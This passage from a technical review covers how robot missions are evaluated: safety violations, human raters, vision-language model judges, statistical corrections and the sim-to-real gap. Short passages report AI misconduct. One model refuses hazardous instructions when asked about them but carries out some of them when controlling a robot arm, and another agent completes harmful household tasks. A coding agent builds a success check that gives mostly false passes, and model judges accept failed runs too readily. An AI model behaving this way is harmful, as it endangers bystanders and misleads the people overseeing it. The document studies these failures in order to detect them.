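Giving credit for each goal condition can show that a mission is improving before it first succeeds, but the score depends on how the tester divides up the goal. Run C meets three of the five conditions above, so it scores 60%. It would have scored zero if the tester had listed only the two conditions about left and right.

A robot that does nothing can also earn partial credit. If both apples had started on the left half of the table, a motionless robot would have met four of the five conditions, more than run C did. The tester should therefore also report the score of the starting state.

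Some goals, such as the BEHAVIOR task with two apples and two jars, have several acceptable end states. To give partial credit fairly, a run should be scored against the acceptable end state it matches best. Violations should be kept separate from partial credit, because meeting one more goal condition does not make up for breaking a glass.

### Harmful completions

Successful runs often break safety rules. Li and colleagues describe SafeVLA-Bench, which checks simulator recordings against rules written in temporal logic. Robot controllers with success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28% of runs. On the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa, 38 to 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule. A tester can also calculate the percentage of successful runs that break a rule for a single mission.

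If a request is dangerous, completing it is a failure. SafeAgentBench, also covered in the review, gives simulated household agents hazardous tasks and records how often they refuse and how often they cause the harm. The agent ProgPrompt refused 7% of the detailed hazardous tasks and reached the harmful end state in 51%. In the remaining 42%, it neither refused nor caused the intended harm. Those runs aren't evidence of caution, because a more capable agent might have completed the tasks.

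Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for running the test. In another study in the review, GPT-6 Astra controlled a physical robot arm in 15 hazardous trials. It refused none of them and completed the harmful action in four. When the researcher showed it the same starting images and asked whether it would carry out the instructions, it declined all 15. It agreed to all 15 harmless instructions, so it could tell harmful from harmless instructions when asked.

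### Human raters

People can notice problems that no coded condition covers. In one robot-learning benchmark that Li and colleagues discuss, nine simulated walking and crawling controllers earned more than 75% of a reference reward, but human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally.

In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) review about 150 methods of judging robot behaviour and find that judgments that take fewer resources and can be made more often tend to be less credible. They regard a person's verdict as the closest to what the task was meant to achieve, though people can be subjective and inconsistent. How a tester organises the rating therefore matters.

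The tester first has to decide what the raters will see. If they see only the request, "Place the apples where they belong", they may accept both run A and run C, because both leave a tidy table. If they see the reference intent, they can tell that run C is wrong. Giving one group the request and another the reference intent can be useful. If the first group accepts run C and the second rejects it, the request was probably ambiguous, and the robot should have asked for clarification.

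Raters should work blind, without knowing which system or version produced a run, what the model claimed or how other judges voted. The tester should also shuffle the recordings, so that raters don't see all the runs from one version together. RoboArena, which compares robot controllers in several laboratories, uses double-blind comparisons, in which the people involved don't know which controller is running.

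RoboArena's raters choose the better of two runs, and the project combines their choices into a ranking. Pairwise comparison helps decide whether a repair has improved a mission, but the better run may still be unacceptable. Most raters would probably prefer run B to run C, though the person who made the request would be happy with neither. Validation therefore also needs a separate verdict on each run.

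That verdict can have more than two levels. In ArmnetBench, a set of tests on low-cost robot arms, an operator labels each run successful, suboptimal or failed. In reward sketching, another method that Wan and colleagues describe, a person watches a video and draws a curve from 0 to 1 showing the robot's progress at each moment. The curve can help locate when a run went wrong. However, if raters must combine progress and safety in one number, one may lower the curve when the glass falls while another keeps raising it because the apples are nearly in place. Separate questions about the goal, the constraints and the side effects are clearer.

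At least two people should rate the same runs independently, after discussing a few practice examples. The tester can then report how often they agree, with a correction for chance such as kappa. Wan and colleagues note that researchers rarely report the error rate of the human raters they use as a reference. A tester can estimate it by mixing in runs with known faults, such as swapped apples or a displaced glass. If three raters each make a mistake 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong in 2.8% of cases:

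3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

But if the camera angle hides the glass, all three will miss it, and adding more raters won't help.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can check far more recordings than a person has time to watch. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 attempts by robot arms, taken from 12 real-world and two simulated sources. Each model received the instruction and either video or still images of the attempt, then judged whether the attempt had succeeded. The correct answers came from the original sources, where people or simulator rules had assigned most of the labels.

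The main score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of successes accepted + share of failures rejected) / 2

A judge that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, but its plain accuracy can be much higher if most recordings have the same outcome. RoboFAC-7B, a specialised model, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which 79.7% of the recordings were failures. On a balanced sample of 60, it rejected all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes, so its balanced accuracy was only (0.067 + 1) / 2, or 0.53.

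The table shows results for six of the models. The assembly recordings involve small parts that have to fit together, and the last column comes from 30 household recordings, all of failures.

| Model | Average balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy on assembly | Share of the 30 failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
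| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Even the best model misjudged roughly one attempt in four. Larger and newer models may do better, since the benchmark didn't include the strongest ones available in late 2026. But the benchmark also leaves out many borderline attempts, such as those ArmnetBench's operator had labelled suboptimal, so a judge may do worse on a complete set of runs.

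Some models, such as Guardian and RoboFAC-7B, are trained specifically to detect robot failures. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five such models with the general models they were built from, and none scored higher than its original. The review by Li and colleagues contains a similar result for RoboJev-27B, which reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new recordings from a setting that also appeared in its training data, but did no better than its original model on recordings from other laboratories and robots. A tester should therefore measure a judge's accuracy on recordings of the mission under test.

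### Typical errors of model judges

The models had the most trouble when success depended on physical contact. In one FailBench example, a gripper never closed on some grapes. The grapes seemed to be between its fingers in one camera view, but two other views showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B-it received all three views and classified the attempt as a success. In another recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl stayed empty, but the model's explanation described the apple as clearly visible inside it.

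Both errors favour a verdict of success. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the model's explanations and often found that it identified an uncertainty and then accepted the attempt anyway. This is only an impression, since they examined a small share of the errors and followed no fixed procedure. But other studies also suggest that models accept too readily. In one that Li and colleagues cite, a model accepted 61 of 101 failed runs. More reasoning may not help, since Gemma's wrong answers came with longer explanations than its right ones.

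The evidence is less consistent on mistakes like the one in run C. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models mostly detected when a robot handled the wrong object or colour, but another study in the review found that Robometer, a reward model that scores robot videos, tended to rate wrong-object failures above real successes. A tester should try a judge on swapped apples before using it on the apple task.

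The wording of the instruction can also change the judge's verdict. In one test of progress scores, GPT-5.1 rated the same recording as a failure under one paraphrase and a success under another in 15.3% of cases where only the vocabulary changed. The rate was 30.0% when the paraphrases changed the perspective on the action and its goal. A tester can give the judge several phrasings of the reference intent and send the recording to a person if the verdict changes.

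In a further FailBench test, Gemini 3 Flash first chose the part of the scene that would decide the outcome, then judged video cropped to that part. Its average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 others wrong. In the apple task, a close view of the apples could exclude the fallen glass, so the judge should use the full picture to look for side effects.

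Using several models helps only a little. A majority vote of the three strongest scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote should have reached about 0.82 overall.

In simulation, coded conditions can read contact directly, so there is little reason to use a model to check whether the gripper is touching an apple. The model is more useful for detecting events that no condition covers. Ordinary simulated images seem suitable for this, because the FailBench models ranked almost the same on simulated and real recordings. Images from a learned video model need a separate check. Wan and colleagues describe one judge whose accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded and generated videos.

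### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

A judge that accepts some failures can make a poor mission look much better than it is. Let p be the true success rate, t the share of good runs that the judge accepts, and f the share of bad runs that it accepts. The success rate it reports is:

m = pt + (1 − p)f

Suppose t is 0.95 and f is 0.30. A mission that really succeeds 90% of the time gets a reported rate of 88.5%, which is close. A mission that succeeds only 20% of the time gets 43%, more than twice its true rate. If the tester knows t and f, the formula can be reversed:

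p = (m − f) / (t − f)

For the weaker mission, (0.43 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) gives the true rate of 0.20. The tester can estimate t and f by having people label a sample of runs, but small samples make the correction uncertain, especially if t and f are close.

Changing the judge's prompt can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. In one study that Li and colleagues review, a revised instruction cut the share of bad clips the judge accepted from 26.1% to zero, but the judge then accepted only 68.8% of the good ones.

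The error rates can also change when someone repairs the mission. Another study adjusted a simulated controller and raised its success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. In some of the remaining failures, the object was still hovering when it should have come to rest. The same judge accepted 31.1% of such failures before the change and 50.0% afterwards, because more of them now looked like successes. The tester therefore has to measure t and f again after a substantial repair.

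A success test that an agent makes for itself needs at least as much checking. In another case from the review, a coding agent used only 16 runs to calibrate its own test of whether an object was in place. The test later returned 699 success results, 91% of which were wrong.

### Comparing predicted and executed outcomes

Some robots predict the results of their actions, which gives the tester another check. *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (Quartey, Castro and colleagues, 2026) presents PACTS, a method that generates a short series of movements and the facts those movements should make true. For the apples, it might predict a 90% chance that "red apple on the right" will be true ten steps later.

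The researchers ran the movements in simulation and compared each prediction z, a number from 0 to 1, with the simulator's value y, which is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false. They used three measures for each number of steps ahead:

- **Agreement** is the share of facts for which z falls on the correct side of 0.5.
- **The Brier score** is the average of (z − y)².
- **Log loss** is the average of −ln(z) when the fact is true and −ln(1 − z) when it is false.

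A prediction of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.01 if the fact is true and 0.81 if it is false. The corresponding log losses are 0.11 and 2.30. Agreement is the same for predictions of 0.6 and 0.9, while the Brier score and log loss penalise confident mistakes more heavily.

PACTS achieved nearly perfect agreement over the whole prediction period. Its Brier scores and log losses were well below those of simple predictors that ignored the robot's actions and used only how often each fact was true. This comparison matters because many facts stay the same for long periods, so predicting no change can be right most of the time.

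On a two-dimensional pushing task, PACTS also classified the facts more accurately than a separately trained predictor, with 92 to 94% accuracy compared with 75 to 84%. On two simulated kitchen tasks, it was more accurate than the predictor in two of the four technical settings and less accurate in the other two.

The predictions can help a robot recover from a disturbance. In one demonstration, someone closed a door that the robot had just opened. The system detected that its plan no longer applied, reopened the door and continued. But while the robot is working, PACTS uses its own predictions to decide whether the robot has met the goal. It updates them from new camera images but has no independent source of the facts, so its reports of completion need the same checking as any other model's.

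In a simulator, a tester can make that check by recording each prediction beside the true state. If the robot predicts that the red apple will stay in the gripper and the simulator shows it falling, the mismatch shows when the failure happened. But matching predictions don't show that the robot understood the request, because in run C it could predict the swapped arrangement perfectly and then produce it.

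### Combining the judges

A tester can combine these methods so that people spend their time on the runs where their judgment matters most:

1. Apply the coded conditions to the full recording of every run, and list any changes to other objects.
2. Give a vision-language model the video and the reference intent, but not the coded results or the mission model's report. Ask separate questions about the goal, the constraints and the side effects.
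3. Send a run to people if the two verdicts differ, the model's answer changes with the wording, or the recording shows an unexpected change. People should also review refusals and clarifying questions, and any run in which the robot should have asked but didn't.
4. Send people a random sample of the runs on which the judges agree, since both may have missed the same fault.
5. If the raters disagree about what the reference intent requires, ask the person who made the request, then score all the runs against the updated reference.

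The random sample also allows the tester to estimate the overall success rate. Suppose there are 200 runs. Both judges accept 150, both reject 20, and they disagree on 30. People review all 30 disagreements and accept 18. They also review all 20 rejected runs and agree with every rejection. Finally, they check a random 30 of the 150 accepted runs and find one failure, which suggests about five failures among the 150. The estimated success rate is:

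(145 + 18) / 200 = 81.5%

However, 30 runs is a small sample. With one failure among them, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate among accepted runs goes up to about 17%, so as many as 25 of the 150 could be failures. If a mistake could hurt someone, people should review more of the accepted runs, starting with those in which the robot came close to a person or a fragile object.

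## What simulated results say about real robots

People who judge a simulated run see only how the robot handles simulated apples. The physical robot will handle real ones in changing light, on a table that may hold objects missing from the simulation, such as a cup of coffee. To find out how well simulated results predict real ones, researchers run the same systems in a simulator and on a physical robot and compare the scores. Nearly all of this work concerns control policies, such as vision-language-action (VLA) models.

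### Correlation and rank violation

Suppose each of N systems has a success rate S in simulation and R in reality. Researchers usually compare the two sets of scores with the Pearson correlation, r:

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²]

Here S̄ and R̄ are the averages over all N systems. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

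The second common measure is the Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV), which concerns the order of the systems. If simulation and reality put systems i and j in different orders, the violation is the real difference between them, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|. If the orders agree, it is zero. The MMRV takes the worst violation for each system and averages these:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

An MMRV of zero means that every pair is in the right order. Consider three systems:

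| System | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The correlation is 0.0817 / √(0.1267 × 0.0717), or about 0.86. Only A and B are in the wrong order, and they differ by 0.2 in reality, so the MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3, or about 0.13.

Despite the correlation of 0.86, a developer who chose the best system in simulation would pick B, which fails twice as often as A on the real robot. Every simulated success rate is also 5 to 30 percentage points too low.

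Neither measure shows whether the simulated rates match the real ones. If each simulated rate were exactly half the real one, r would be 1 and the MMRV would be 0. Someone could rely on that simulator to choose between systems, but not to find out whether a single mission will work nine times in ten.

MMRV can also be low when the simulator ranks systems wrongly, if the systems are about equally good. If three systems succeed 80%, 79% and 78% of the time in reality and the simulator exactly reverses those scores, r is −1 but the MMRV is only 0.017. The value is low because choosing the wrong system would reduce the real success rate by at most two percentage points.

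### Physics simulators compared with real robots

The MMRV comes from SIMPLER, a simulator released in 2024. Its developers had identified differences in camera images and robot control as the main obstacles to matching real results. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares SIMPLER with two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. The researchers tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, two of which they left out for SIMPLER. They changed the appearance of the scene, the positions of objects, the wording of the instruction or the objects themselves. Altogether they made 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The table gives the correlations:

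| What changed | SIMPLER | VLA-Arena | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, such as lighting or blur | 0.701 | 0.241 | 0.672 |
| Positions of objects | 0.420 | 0.858 | 0.865 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.086 | 0.987 | 0.722 |
| Unfamiliar objects | not tested | 0.814 | 0.882 |
| Average correlation | 0.402 | 0.725 | 0.785 |
| Average MMRV | 0.128 | 0.060 | 0.030 |

REALM did best on average, but VLA-Arena was the only one to rank all five policies correctly when the wording changed. Someone testing how a robot responds to different phrasings might therefore prefer VLA-Arena, though it predicted the effect of lighting poorly. SIMPLER is older than all five policies, so its low scores here don't show how well it worked for the policies of its time.

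These differences between simulators are uncertain. Each correlation is based on only five policies, so a correlation of 0.785 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.98. The real-robot scores are noisy too. With five real runs per task, each score is based on about 45 runs, so a policy that succeeds half the time has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

The researchers also asked whether policies fail for the same reasons in simulation as in reality. For each policy, they scaled the damage done by each kind of change:

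sensitivity = (best success rate − success rate under this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate)

The best and worst rates are taken across the kinds of change, so the most harmful change scores 1 and the least harmful 0. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects did the most damage (an average of 1.00), followed by new positions (0.68), new wording (0.24) and new appearance (0.01). REALM reproduced this order but exaggerated the effect of wording (0.47). In VLA-Arena, new positions did the most damage and new wording almost none (0.03), so it understated the effect of wording even though it ranked the policies correctly under new wording. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might choose the right policy but neglect to test paraphrases.

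Small differences between the simulated and real objects seem to matter less. When the researchers replaced a banana in REALM with corn, a carrot and three other objects, the success rates changed but the ranking of the policies did not. They conclude that the simulator's general fidelity matters more than an exact match of objects. That may be true for ranking policies, but a success rate measured with one object can't be used for an object with a different shape.

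Giving the policies a little training in REALM raised the average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878 and halved the MMRV to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulated policies no longer responded realistically to the different kinds of change, perhaps because they had learned one fixed way of doing each task. Only comparison with the real results showed which number was best, so another robot or set of tasks may need a different number. Training also lowered some policies' simulated success rates, including on stacking a cube, so better agreement with reality doesn't require higher success rates.

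### Simulators built from recordings of real scenes

Building a simulated copy of a particular room by hand takes time. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a tabletop scene from a single video. The system reconstructs each object's shape and position, and a vision-language model supplies physical properties such as mass and friction. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, simulated and real results had a mean correlation of 0.911 and a mean MMRV of 0.018.

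Five general-purpose policies attempted the four easier tasks without extra training, and three policies attempted the harder ones after training on 50 real demonstrations per task. The correlation for each harder task is therefore based on only three points. If simulated and real scores were unrelated, three points would give a correlation above 0.9 about 14% of the time. High correlations on several tasks are much less likely to be due to chance, but the average correlation gives little idea of how far to trust the result for any one task.

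Ranawaka and colleagues also scored the separate parts of each task, which raised the mean correlation from 0.90 to 0.95. On a long task, one difficult step can make almost every run fail and hide differences between systems. For the apples, a tester could compare how often the robot finds, lifts and places each apple in simulation and in reality. If only the lifting rates differ, the simulated friction or the gripper is a likely cause.

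PolaRiS, another system for recreating real scenes, had a mean correlation more than 0.59 lower in the same test. But a competing team ran the test, and they used policies that hadn't been trained in either simulator. PolaRiS normally relies on a small amount of training in simulation to improve its agreement with reality. The result is good evidence that PolaRiS works less well without this training, but it doesn't show which system is better when each is used as its developers intended.

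*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a panoramic photograph of a room. The team tested four policies on three tasks, with familiar and unfamiliar scenes and objects, using 100 simulated and 20 real runs for each combination. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.91 and were close in value. That closeness is more useful for predicting a real success rate than a high correlation alone.

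But the 0.91 combines easy and difficult conditions, which can raise a correlation even when a simulator is bad at comparing systems. Suppose systems A and B succeed 80% and 70% of the time in familiar scenes, and 30% and 20% in new ones. A simulator that swaps their scores in both settings ranks the wrong system first each time, but the correlation over the four points is still 0.92 because the simulator correctly predicts that new scenes are harder. Testers should therefore always check the ranking separately. Lu and colleagues report that their simulator also preserved the ranking of policies.

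They also sent a robot to find named objects in a house, using a method that looks for visual clues to where the object might be. The paths it took in the real house and in a reconstruction of it differed by less than 0.3 metres on average. This task is closer to a mission than picking up a cup, because the robot has to decide where to go. But the comparison doesn't show whether the robot reached the right object equally often in both.

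### Learned simulators

Testing a policy inside a learned video model avoids having to build a scene from separate objects. Google has evaluated Gemini Robotics policies this way with its Veo model. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989, the highest of any system discussed here.

The researchers took the first camera images from real runs in RoboArena, which compares robot control policies across several laboratories. Starting from these images, eight policies acted inside the video model in 4,186 runs of 30 seconds each. GPT-4o scored every run from 0 to 5, and the researchers compared each policy's score with its place on RoboArena's leaderboard. If we treat the eight policies as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.94 to 0.998.

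The scoring system contributed to this result. The videos often went wrong on contact, when objects changed shape or fell apart, but a policy still earned points for approaching or touching the right object. When the researchers counted only successful runs, the correlation fell to 0.901. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, it was 0.944 for the detailed score and 0.876 for the success rate. The success-rate correlations are still high, and they are more relevant to a mission tester, who usually needs to know whether the robot finished the job.

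The model judge also scored runs too high. In about 100 runs that people checked, its scores averaged roughly one point higher than theirs, and it sometimes reported success when the scene had hardly changed. Adding one point to every score would not change the correlation, so a correlation of 0.989 is possible even if the judge greatly overstates how well the robots perform.

The researchers then edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a disaster site. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. But the leaderboard came from tests in ordinary laboratories, and no one repeated the tests with a real robot in a mine. The result shows that changing the background had little effect on the ranking, but not that the video model can predict how dust, darkness or uneven ground would affect a robot.

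In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real results more directly. They tested four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, moving a mug and sweeping up small pieces. Each version of a policy started from the same 20 arrangements in the learned simulator and on the real robot. Simulated and real scores rose together on all four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly higher than the real ones on three.

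Including half-trained policies makes a strong correlation easier to achieve, because it widens the spread of scores. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude only that a policy that does much better than another in simulation will probably do better in reality too. The 20 arrangements resembled the simulator's training data, so the test doesn't cover new kinds of scene. The simulator also needed about six hours of recordings from the real robot for each task, so a team with no access to the robot couldn't build it. A team that wants to test one mission may find it quicker to run it on the robot.

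### Correcting simulated results with real trials

Anyone who needs a success rate for one mission can use a few real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference, and SureSim, a method that Badithela, Snyder and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies it to robots. The tester chooses n situations at random and runs each one twice, in simulation and on the real robot. A further N situations are run only in simulation. The estimated real success rate is:

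estimate = (simulated success rate in the N runs) + (real rate − simulated rate in the n pairs)

Suppose the apple mission succeeds in 86% of 1,000 simulated runs, and the 50 paired trials give these results:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 39 | 6 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 4 |

In the 50 paired situations, the mission succeeded 90% of the time in simulation and 80% on the robot, so the simulator overestimated success by 10 percentage points. Subtracting those 10 points from the 86% success rate in the larger simulated sample gives an estimate of 76% for the real robot. This is lower than the 80% seen on the robot because the paired situations seem to have been slightly easier than those in the larger sample.

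The uncertainty has two sources, one from each set of runs:

variance = Var(S)/N + Var(R − S)/n

S and R are 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. The 95% confidence interval is about 66–86%. The 50 real trials alone would give about 69–91%, so adding 1,000 simulated runs narrowed the interval by only about two percentage points.

The gain is small because the simulator is only moderately good at predicting which runs will fail. The correlation between simulated and real outcomes in the 50 pairs is 0.5. This correlation compares individual runs, while those in the previous studies compare the average scores of several systems. A simulator could rank eight systems perfectly and still be no better than chance at predicting which starting arrangement will make one of them drop an apple.

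A more flexible version of the method gives the simulated results a weight w:

estimate = (real rate in the pairs) + w × (simulated rate in the N runs − simulated rate in the pairs)

With the best weight, n paired trials are worth this many real trials on their own:

n_eff = n / (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

Here ρ is the correlation between the paired outcomes. For 50 pairs and 1,000 additional simulated runs, the values are:

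| Correlation between paired outcomes | Equivalent number of real trials |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 66 |
| 0.8 | 128 |
| 0.95 | 356 |

If simulated and real outcomes are unrelated, the best weight for the simulated runs is zero, and adding more runs doesn't help. Giving them full weight would make the estimate worse. In the apple example, the margin of error would grow from 11 percentage points to about 14. A constant bias in the simulation does much less harm, because it can be measured in the paired trials and subtracted.

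These calculations are approximate and can be badly wrong when there are few disagreements. If all 50 pairs had agreed, the variance formula would give a margin of only about 2 points, even though simulation and reality could still disagree in up to 7% of situations. A tester with so few trials needs a method that gives valid intervals for small samples.

The simulated and physical runs in each pair should also use the same request, starting arrangement and saved mission. If the language model writes a new mission for the physical run, a disagreement may come from the new program rather than the physics. The tester also has to choose situations at random from those the robot will meet, because a correction measured on an empty table may not hold on a crowded one.

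Finally, the real runs need to be judged against the reference intent. Otherwise the interval may be narrow and statistically correct, but it will only show how often the robot meets a faulty success condition.

### Does the evidence apply to generated missions?

These correlations don't automatically apply to missions written by a language model. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, the researchers gave each simulated task the same skill and success condition as its real counterpart. That is the right design for studying a simulator, but it doesn't test whether the task itself was the right one.

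Some errors in generated missions should carry over to the real robot almost unchanged. Given the same information, a language model that confuses the person's right with the robot's right will write the same bad goal for real apples as for simulated ones, regardless of friction.

The language model often receives different information in simulation than on a real robot. A simulator can give it a complete list of objects with exact positions, whereas a real robot has to build the list from its cameras. The robot may report one apple instead of two, or label a green apple as a pear. The model may then write a different mission, or ask a question it never asked in simulation. A tester can check for this by giving the model the simulator's list and then the list produced by the robot's own perception software. If the mission changes, success in simulation with a perfect list is weak evidence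 of what the complete system will do.

In their review of robot programs written by language models, Li and colleagues note that studies rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also passes on a real robot. EduSim-LLM, for example, tested 108 instructions on simulated robots but did not estimate how often the scripts would work on physical ones. Li and colleagues list the link between simulation and reality as one of five things that current reports usually omit, along with the cost of testing, the variation between runs, the judge's error rate and whether the program's author could see the judge.

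The SPINE planners for outdoor robots are an exception, because their developers have published physical trials as well as simulated ones. SPINE completed 94.3% of its simulated missions, while SPINE-HT succeeded in 87.5% of its physical ones. SPINE-HT ran only 16 physical missions, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 62% to 98%. The difference between these rates doesn't measure the effect of moving from simulation to reality, since the planners and the missions were different. Measuring that effect would require running the same planner on the same missions in simulation and on physical robots.

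Even so, the physical result supports the claim that the complete system, with its real sensors, radios and motors, can carry out missions of this kind outdoors, which no simulated result can do. It supports a claim about what people want only if someone other than the planner's developers stated each mission's purpose and judged the outcome.

Scoring a real trial in stages is useful because it separates planning failures from execution failures. In KnowNo's office kitchen trials, wrong plans caused 13% of the trials to fail, and physical execution caused about another 11% to fail. Better simulated grasping might help developers reduce the execution failures, but it would not fix the wrong plans.

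### Physical mismatch and missing human context

Simulated results can mislead in two ways that need different remedies. The first is that the simulator's physics or images differ from the real world's, as when the simulated apple is too sticky, the motors respond too quickly or the camera images are too clean. Developers can measure the real objects, reconstruct the room or retrain a video model, then run paired trials to see whether the predictions have improved. The studies above show that this can work, at least for tabletop tasks.

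The second is a lack of human context. A simulator contains only what somebody put into it, and making its physics more realistic doesn't add facts about the people the robot works for. Four kinds of missing information matter most for missions.

**Unmodelled objects.** A simulated robot can't knock over a glass that nobody added to the simulated table. Reconstructing the table from a video helps, because the copy will include the glass and everything else in view. But the glass's shape doesn't show that it holds someone's medicine and has to stay within reach. The table may also look different an hour after the video was recorded.

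Simulated bystanders follow rules or a generated routine. A real child may grab an apple from the robot's gripper, and a visitor who doesn't know what the robot is doing may stand in its way to watch. A tester can simulate either event after thinking of it, but a better physics engine won't help the tester think of it.

Two people with identical tables may prefer the apples on opposite sides. Even a perfect simulation of the table can't show which side is right for each person, because it would be the same for both.

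If someone moves the red apple back to the left during a run, the behaviour tree for the apple task will return it to the right. A simulated trial would normally count this as successful recovery, but if the person moved the apple because they had changed their mind, the robot is undoing their choice. The robot can't tell from the apple's movement whether the person has changed their mind, so it has to ask, or the person needs a way to tell it.

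Even a perfect physical simulator would leave this gap. Its results would have a correlation of 1 with real results and an MMRV of 0, and every simulated trial would match its real counterpart. A mission that reversed the apples would still pass every run, simulated or real, as long as both used the same reversed success condition.

Some failures that look like problems with the robot come from how the test defines success. In one analysis that Li and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the failed runs involved a success condition that the instruction either didn't mention or contradicted. Simulating friction more accurately wouldn't have changed those results.

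A trial with a physical robot can also lack human context. If a researcher plays the user in a tidy laboratory, with a fixed script and no visitors, the trial includes real friction but simplifies the human situation much as the simulation does. To learn about preferences and changes of mind, testers need to work with the people who will use the robot, preferably where they will use it. Those people should be free to interrupt, and the tester should record each interruption and the person's reason for it. Ten such sessions may reveal more about a misunderstood request than another thousand simulated runs, though they would be far too few to estimate the rate of rare accidents.

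### Where simulation is worth using

Simulation makes tests easier to repeat. On a real robot, the 4,186 runs in RoboWorld would have taken about 35 hours, plus about 140 hours of human work if resetting the scene took two minutes per run. In simulation, Jeon and colleagues needed about 100 hours on a single graphics processor, and that work can be divided among several machines. Every run can also start from exactly the same arrangement, so a developer who repairs a mission can check whether the repair fixed the original failure.

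Simulation is also the right place to test situations that would be dangerous to create on purpose. Nobody should have to put a hand in front of a moving arm 59 times to show that the robot stops. A tester can simulate the hand arriving at different speeds and angles, then check the stopping distance on the real robot with a dummy hand. Simulation can also produce rare combinations that might take years to occur by themselves, such as an apple slipping and a camera failing in the same second. The results show how the mission responds to such an event, but not how often it will happen.

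When checking intent, simulation helps most before the robot moves any real object, because the person can see how the model interpreted the instruction. Someone who would approve the sentence "place each apple on its proper side" may object as soon as they see the red apple going the wrong way. For this check, showing the objects clearly and from the person's own viewpoint matters far more than simulating friction accurately.

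Simulation can reproduce some of these errors even when a learned model generates the images. In one RoboArena task, the policy PaliGemma Fast chose the wrong object on the real robot. Jeon and colleagues found that it also chose the wrong one in RoboWorld when started from the same image. Another policy, π0.5, succeeded both on the real robot and in RoboWorld.

A simulated failure can be strong evidence of a problem with the mission, depending on its cause. If the mission names the wrong apple or leaves out a step, it will probably fail on a real table too, so the developer should fix it before trying it there. If the apple slips or falls apart in a generated video, the simulator may be at fault, and a quick real trial can show whether it is. A simulated success is harder to interpret, because it is good evidence only if the physics, the success condition and the simulated people are all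 close enough to the real situation.
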